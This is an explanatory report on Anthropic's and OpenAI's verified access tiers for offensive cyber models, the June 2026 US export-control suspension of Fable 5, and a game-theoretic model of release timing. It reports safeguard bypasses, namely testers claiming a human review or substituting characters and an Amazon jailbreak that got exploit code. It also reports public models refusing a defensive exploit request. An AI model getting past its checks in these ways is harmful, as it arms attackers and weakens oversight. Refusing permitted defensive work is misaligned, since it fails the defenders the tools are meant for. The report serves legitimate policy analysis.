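This could help hospitals and utilities that already pay for security software but have no researchers of their own who could be vetted. It carries some risk, because attackers could also use a detailed list of unpatched flaws. The approach still depends on customers scanning only code they own.

### The Cyber Verification Program, tier by tier

People who need to work with the model directly have to apply. Anthropic had been running a free programme that loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for verified security professionals. On 6 October it combined this with Project Glasswing to form a new Cyber Verification Program, which also covers Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work".

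The new programme has three tiers. One takes its name from red teams, the groups that attack an organisation's systems with its permission in order to find weaknesses. These are the terms as of early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that reported flaws are real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
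| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Defense Access is for security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work.

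For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant does red teaming professionally. A company's own red team has to name its leader, show that the company runs a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm can cite a professional accreditation or a recent credit for finding a listed vulnerability. A small firm with neither can still qualify if its business registration is at least a year old, it has two certified testers, and it can supply public information about its services and a document such as a redacted client report.

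Specialized Access has the fewest restrictions. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government, and applicants must explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, since Anthropic thinks most operators only need the Defense tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, so the companies Anthropic picked in the spring still have the widest access.

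Some uses remain off limits to everyone. They include mass destruction of data, knocking services offline, causing physical damage, extortion and election interference.

Anthropic also sets security rules for verified accounts, since anyone who steals a login gains its access. Defense members must use a second login step and replace their API keys, the passwords that programs use, at least every seven days. From 15 December they can no longer use API keys at all. Red Team members also need company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic and background checks on staff. These rules address the kind of weakness behind the April leak, but Anthropic relies on organisations to attest that they follow them.

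Members give up some privacy in return. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days, and its staff can review the ones that automated monitoring flags. Customers who already have an exemption from data retention can keep it. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes security specialists as accepting closer surveillance in exchange for Claude without its filters. The loss of privacy could matter a lot to a security firm, because its prompts may contain details of flaws that its clients haven't fixed.

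Anthropic may turn away an organisation that meets the formal requirements. In October it listed reasons for doing so, including the risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the abilities on or use them for something else.

### How much each tier unlocks

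LeMagIT's description, "without its filters", applies only to some members. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 CyScenarioBench tasks at different levels of access. Without access to the programme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards.

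Most of the tasks presumably involve attacking something, which would explain why the Defense tier blocks nearly all of them. A maintainer with Defense Access can use Anthropic's strongest model, but probably can't get it to carry out an attack from start to finish. The classifiers did not intervene on these tasks for Red Team members, so protection against misuse in that tier comes from the vetting, the limit on users and the monitoring.

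Anthropic said the evaluations made it confident that it could safely offer advanced cyber abilities to more defenders. They show that the classifiers treat the tiers differently, as intended. But the safety of Red Team Access depends mostly on Anthropic approving the right people, which the evaluations cannot measure. Because the benchmark consists largely of attacks, it also provides little evidence of how often the Defense tier blocks work it is supposed to allow.

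### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had instead started with models it was already selling and built a verification scheme around them. It never announced a general-purpose model that it would keep from the public. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published on 5 February with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from either a defender or an attacker. OpenAI therefore proposed to judge the user as well as the request.

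OpenAI also expected many other developers to release models with similar abilities soon, including open-weight ones. That made getting good models to defenders first more urgent and withholding them less useful. At first, researchers who needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

On 14 April, a week after the announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI widened the scheme. According to TestingCatalog, the company planned to include thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. People in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained further for security work and that refused fewer security requests. It would help with tasks such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code.

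GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. It was hardly any better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which anyone could use. An updated version reproduced 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in a test called CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), so at this stage the restriction mainly limited who could use a model that refused fewer requests.

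The later cyber models seem to be stronger as well as more willing to help. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, released in August, to find two unknown flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Together the flaws could let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, and Google has since fixed them (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* calls the model a major leap in security research and emphasises that the company trained it to stay within the limits that researchers set.

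With GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI reorganised its scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and checking patches, and individuals aged 18 or over can apply. Red adds advanced security testing and is open only to organisations. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval in addition to Red. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model at first to a small number of customers because of fears about misuse.

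After approval, an administrator must still turn on the looser safeguards, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then choose them for each request. As of late November, Blue members had looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but the same safeguards as the general public on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship. Only organisations with Red could have Astra's safeguards loosened.

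### The same request at different levels

In May, OpenAI published examples of what the levels mean in practice. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The flaw already had a fix, and a defender might want the exploit to check that the fix works.

Ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write the exploit. The user got either a warning that the chat might involve a cybersecurity risk, with a link to Trusted Access, or an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks which version of React a site uses. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and built a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it against.

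The user then asked each model to try the exploit on a live website. This time GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared the attack, tried it on the practice server and broke in.

Nothing in the second request proves that the user has permission to attack the website, so the answer depends on what OpenAI already knows about the user. This is the main argument for verified access. The spies who misused Claude Code in 2025 only had to claim that they worked for security firms. Under either company's programme, they would now need documents to support that claim.

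Documents can mislead too, since an intelligence agency could set up a real testing firm, hire two certified testers and wait a year. Honest members can also lose control of their accounts, so since June OpenAI has required phishing-resistant logins from individuals with access to its most permissive models. Some tasks, including stealing credentials, stay blocked even for the highest tier, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

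### "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI defines levels of cyber ability in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. Models at the "High" level could help with anything from complex intrusions to developing zero-day exploits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

OpenAI expected its models to reach the High level some months before one did. GPT-5 scored 27% on break-in exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December the company was planning as though every new model could reach High, as Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported. When GPT-5.3-Codex did so in February, OpenAI added safeguards and intended Trusted Access to spare defenders their worst effects. By July, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including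 the cheapest, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

Above High is "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it:

- Without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish.

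In early August OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule this out for Astra, a model in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing. On 3 September it released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra is the company's first model at the Critical level.

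Even a Critical rating does not stop OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI argues that it had made Astra's safeguards strong enough. It trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, and it monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools. In the overview, OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison doesn't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

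By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached much the same position, though only OpenAI had a formal threshold. OpenAI had released a model at its highest level of cyber risk. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview but was now selling a model of the Mythos class to the public with classifiers in front of it. OpenAI's release therefore does not show that it is the less cautious company.

### A few partners or thousands of users

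The contrast was much sharper in April, when OpenAI had thousands of verified users and roughly 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). Even after the June expansion, Anthropic's Glasswing program had only about 200 partners (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026).

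Anthropic gave access to a short list of organisations that it could get to know and whose security it could examine. OpenAI reached far more defenders, but it could not know thousands of individuals nearly as well. It had to rely on identity checks to discourage or expose dishonest users, and Lbath and colleagues noted that nobody has measured whether the checks work.

But the April comparison exaggerates the difference in philosophy, because the companies were restricting different kinds of models. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a more permissive version of a model already on sale, while Mythos Preview could build exploits that earlier models could not. A person familiar with another OpenAI model told Axios it was roughly on par with Mythos. OpenAI gave that model first to a small group, the defenders of critical infrastructure, and did the same with GPT-6 Cyber. Both companies appear to restrict a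 model to fewer people when it could do more harm without its safeguards.

The remaining difference matters most to people who work alone. An independent researcher with Anthropic's Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, the company's best model, but the safeguards will probably block most attack-like work. Daybreak Blue gives the same researcher looser safeguards, but not on OpenAI's best general model or any of its specialised cyber models. Neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tier, though OpenAI says a few people have access to Red as an exception.

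### False alarms

In OpenAI's React example, the public model refused a first request that OpenAI itself describes as defensive, so the refusal was a false alarm by the company's own standards. Anthropic's public models will review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in a user's own source code, but the classifiers may interrupt someone who is analysing malware or checking whether an exploit works. Anthropic says it is still working to reduce false alarms in ordinary secure coding, and it warns approved members to expect some blocks on work that their tier allows.

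The safeguards can have little effect on work outside security. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Because the two are the same model, Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards took effect. A scientist would hardly notice the 0.7-point difference, but a penetration tester using a public model may be unable to do almost any of their work, judging by the 50 tasks blocked on Opus 5.5.

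Verified access shifts this burden but does not remove it. The two-day wait for Defense Access is short, but applicants must know about the programme, have a paid account and be willing to hand over an ID. An unpaid maintainer who looks into one security report a year may never apply. Red Team applicants wait longer, and in early December Anthropic was missing its two-week target because of high demand.

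OpenAI is also trying the reverse of verified access. It trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. If OpenAI can identify suspicious users reliably, it can be less strict with everyone else. But a security researcher's normal activity looks suspicious, so this could restrict the same people Trusted Access is supposed to help.

### Two companies as gatekeepers

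On the day Anthropic announced Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that selective access was creating a new centre of power. Security companies, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also need access to the best models, and Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it.

The programmes' terms partly support the criticism. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI tells customers that no contract or purchase guarantees them a place. A security firm that loses access could lose business to a rival that still has it, and would have to complain to the company that made the decision.

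A firm that wants to use these models for its clients needs further permission. Anthropic's basic approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm must apply again for each service or product it sells. In October it could apply to offer a service in which its own staff ran the model, but not a product that customers used themselves. By December Anthropic was also accepting applications for products, as long as they were for defensive work and customers could not direct the model. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, had been running on Mythos since August. OpenAI also sells its own security tools, under the Daybreak name. It bars approved users from passing their access on to customers and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Each company therefore decides how its competitors may use a model that it already uses in a competing product.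 Anthropic may have had good safety reasons for opening these routes in this order, but it also had a commercial interest in releasing its own product first.

One answer to the criticism is that two developers control access, not one. SentinelOne was not in Anthropic's launch group, but in May its chief AI officer praised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's announcement. A company that one developer turns down can try the other, and both have reason to compete for respected security firms. Open-weight models also limit either developer's power. But the closer those models get to the restricted ones, the less the restrictions protect anybody, which weakens the case for restricting access at all.

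Anthropic's rules have also become clearer since April, and applicants can now see what evidence they need. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, and an organisation that asks for too high a tier gets the lower one while it waits. The clearer rules make favouritism easier to spot, but Anthropic still has a lot of discretion over the more political grounds for refusal, such as the risk that a government might compel access.

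Anthropic now reviews applicants for the most powerful tier together with the US government. This partly answers the objection to a private company choosing who gets dangerous tools. It is less reassuring to a bank or power company in another country, whose access now depends partly on a foreign government. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

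## The US government steps in: export controls and review before release

The US government had been testing AI companies' unreleased models for almost two years when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, for the first time, the government made a company withdraw a model that the public was already using. Only the week before, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of powerful models and ruled out compulsory licensing.

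### Testing by agreement

The testing agreements are with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026, a month after the announcement of Mythos Preview, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

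By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Developers sometimes give it versions with weaker safeguards, so that testers can see what a model would do for someone who got past the normal ones. Testers found they could get around Anthropic's safeguards by claiming a human review had been done or by substituting characters, and Anthropic fixed both problems.

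But the agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no permanent legal standing. Its appointed director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. In June, officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. NIST's website now lists the centre as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

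### What the order sets up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to design a review of models with advanced cyber abilities. It has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
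2. Officials measure the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, consults other officials and decides whether the model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
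4. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners who get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, not the public release. Press reports are often unclear about this, including Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), which describes access "up to 30 days before release". If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October, the order would let the government have access from 1 September at the earliest. The public might get the model weeks or months later, because the order doesn't limit the time between the two releases. Thirty days is also a maximum, reportedly cut from 90 in earlier drafts. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes the cut as a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

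The order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners and no procedure for when officials conclude that a model is too dangerous to release. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is over the threshold.

The section on the review also states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one anyway without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another part of the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

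### How a rule about foreigners stopped service for everyone

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company described the order that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

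The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A US address did not show that a user was allowed access, because the order covered foreigners living in the country. Some people with foreign passports were still allowed access, because the export rules do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign nationals. Many requests also reach a model through another company's software, such as a sales tool or an automated agent, and Anthropic never deals with the person behind them. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, and the Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5.

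The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards and led it to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic called the flaws minor and previously known. It gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight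 could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this result gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the method, which might also have worked for requests that only a stronger model could carry out. Anthropic says the method exposed no such abilities and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders had little to compare with the company's account.

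Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but disputed that one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It suspected that every developer's safeguards have such gaps and that, if so, applying the same standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. The order looked selective, both because the government reportedly had no plans to apply the standard to other companies' models with similar abilities and because of its history with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

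### What it took to lift the controls

The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 before Fable 5. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026). He allowed the company to restore the model for a group of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but Anthropic knew who these organisations were, while anyone could buy Fable 5.

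The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access to Mythos 5 for its remaining partners, including those abroad.

The main technical change was a new safeguard classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes how, within days of the model's return, some users complained that coding tasks were more restricted and that it would not answer basic biology questions. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, programmers had more harmless requests interrupted in order to block something that older models would do anyway. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and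 found them extraordinarily strong, which, if true, makes it harder to see why the old ones warranted an emergency order.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to any model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to that model's safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help the testers. The company will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and show them its reports on attackers before publication. It will take part in the clearinghouse for vulnerability findings that the June order created, and it will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

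Lutnick's letter left the department free to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Each jailbreak would get a score for how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the two sides in June could at least have argued about the same facts. But some of the companies drafting the scale sell the models in question, so a government would have reason to check their scoring.

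### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted foreigners of every nationality, though the rule it relied on is about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

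A more basic problem is that export controls may not cover remote use of a model. US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to them. People who use Fable 5 send a prompt and get an answer, but they never receive the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls don't cover it.

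The department could argue that access may amount to a slow release of the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some replies could themselves be controlled technology if they contain the information needed to build a cyberweapon. The Harvard essay casts doubt on both arguments. The rules already exempt the compiled form of a program from this kind of control, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code, and the letter named the two models, not particular replies.

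Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

### The request to OpenAI

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but the government asked it to start with a small group of partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the partners were around 20 companies that the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which, unlike approval, would not give officials a veto.

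OpenAI complied because it thought this was the surest way to a wider release within weeks. It also said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders, partners abroad and others. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

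The delay was short, but it is unclear what rule it followed. The review framework was not due until August, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below its own "Critical" level. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model had found bugs and some building blocks of an exploit, but had not produced a complete exploit by itself.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic had made government requests to delay a release impossible to refuse. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight, apparently after refusing a request from the government. Outsiders cannot know how much this influenced OpenAI's decision, but from then on any developer asked to delay a release had to consider that refusing could bring similar action, even if the government made no explicit threat.

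### A framework that only some companies have read

According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was complete. The next day officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not plan to publish it.

Public knowledge of the framework comes from leaks. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that it covers closed models, which only their developer can run or share, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security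 environments with detailed records of who uses them, and even the developer's staff have limited access. The limit on staff access is unusual because release restrictions seldom affect what a company does with its unreleased models.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework, so their developers would avoid the paperwork and a possible delay. But customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed, and some developers don't know whether they could submit an open-weight model for review. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared the framework would entrench the biggest companies, which attended the briefing and can prepare for rules that smaller competitors haven't seen.

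The exemption also weakens the framework as a security measure, because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models not far behind the best American ones. The US government may have little choice, since its voluntary review would hardly bind a Chinese company.

The government has said little in reply. It confirmed that it met its deadline but declined to comment when Axios asked about keeping the framework private. The order does not require the framework to be published. There are reasons to keep the benchmark secret, because developers could train models to score just below a known threshold and attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. Those reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, such as who qualifies as a trusted partner, how long a review may take or how a company can appeal.

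Critics with differing views on AI regulation want the framework published. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only tech companies know what is in it. By September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

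Meanwhile, officials kept getting more involved. They already took part in the joint vetting for Anthropic's least restricted tier, and in early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their research on cryptography.

### Who should decide

Critics of the April release had wanted someone other than Anthropic to have a say. Over the summer, the government took a larger role.

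The government and AI developers each know things the other does not. Anthropic could test the Amazon technique on other models within days and explain what it had found. The government can draw on secret intelligence about what foreign attackers are doing, and through CAISI it can compare unreleased models from five competing developers, which no developer can do. This is a strong argument for giving government testers early access, but it does not follow that officials should make the final decision, least of all on the basis of one outside report three days after a launch.

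The department cut off everyone's access to a model within hours, which would be very useful if the danger were real and the developer refused to act. A company left to decide for itself can keep selling, and Sacks claims Anthropic did this. But restoring access took more than two weeks, and defenders had to use weaker models in the meantime.

Voters, courts and Congress can all challenge a government, which should make it easier to hold to account than a company, but in this case they had little information because the directive was a private letter, the framework is secret, and the testing centre has had to pause its public reports. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly name one political party's national committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the other's. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but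 the public might never find out if the rules are unpublished. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects that nobody can tell whether it was.

Many of the critics therefore want legislation, and so does Anthropic. Days before the directive, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model based on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would give oversight to a civilian agency instead of the security services. The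 choice of agency matters because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own uses for unfixed flaws.

A statute could settle the legal basis and require officials to publish their reasons. It would do less for defenders in other countries, who cannot vote for the people making the decision. The June directive treated a hospital in Germany or a Linux maintainer in Japan the same as a Chinese intelligence officer. It also excluded foreign researchers at Anthropic, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the jailbreak. Cutting off foreign defenders can also make Americans less safe, since people abroad maintain much of the software Americans rely on.

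In response, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI. When Axios asked in August whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners, the EU declined to comment and the UK did not answer. The question matters particularly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and needs access to unreleased American models to continue such work.

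## A game-theoretic model of giving defenders the model first

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but did not set its length in advance. In July 2026, Landolt and colleagues tried to calculate how long such a head start should be. They modelled the release of an AI model as a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker, and looked for the best release schedule given the drawbacks of waiting.

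### From disclosure deadlines to release dates

Economists had already studied a similar question about individual flaws. In 2008 Arora, Telang and Xu modelled a coordinator who sets a deadline for publishing a flaw and a software maker who decides when to patch it. According to Landolt and colleagues' summary, the best policy is to publish after a set period rather than immediately or never.

Later economists added users and attackers with motives of their own. In Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2010), an update protects only the people who install it, while the announcement helps attackers. Canann (2019) found that disclosure helps only if enough users install patches and if zero-days are so cheap that the attacker would attack even without disclosure.

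Landolt and colleagues start from Canann's result that if AI makes finding flaws almost free, attackers will find them whether or not anyone discloses them, so the timing of disclosure no longer offers much protection. Defenders can still gain an advantage if they have a better AI model than attackers do, and that depends on the developer.

### The race over each flaw

The developer moves first. It can release the new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender and make the attacker wait a fixed number of one-week rounds, or withhold it from both. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan after working out how the others will respond to it.

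The defender and the attacker then race over each flaw, and each can attempt one step per round. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. Once a patch ships, an attacker who hasn't found the flaw can also build an exploit by reverse-engineering the patch.

Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI model the player has. The five success rates are for finding a flaw, building an exploit, working back from a patch to an exploit, writing a patch, and testing it. Shipping a finished patch always succeeds. A player who fails can try again in the next round, so a step with success rate *p* takes 1/*p* rounds on average.

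An attack does less damage as more users install the patch:

damage in a round = *d* × (1 − share of users with the patch)

share of users with the patch = the smaller of 1 and *ρ* × rounds since shipping

Here *d* is the damage when nobody has the patch, and *ρ* (rho) is the share of users who install it each week. Landolt and colleagues set *ρ* at about 0.11, so everyone has the patch after nine weeks. Three weeks after the patch ships, a third of users have it and an attack does two thirds of *d*. An attacker who already has an exploit when the patch ships can still do about four full rounds' worth of damage before everyone is safe. A better AI model doesn't make users install patches faster in this game.

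### A simplified example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the race is much simpler than the one in the paper. Suppose an old model completes a step with probability 0.25 per round, and a new one with probability 0.5. The defender must complete three steps and then ship the patch, which always succeeds and takes one round. The attacker must complete two steps.

| Who has the new model | Average rounds until the patch ships | Average rounds until the exploit works | Chance that the patch comes first |
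|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 | 8 | 21% |
| Both | 7 | 4 | 11% |
| Only the defender | 7 | 8 | 48% |

With the old model, for instance, each step takes four rounds on average, so the defender needs 3 × 4 + 1 = 13 rounds and the attacker needs 2 × 4 = 8.

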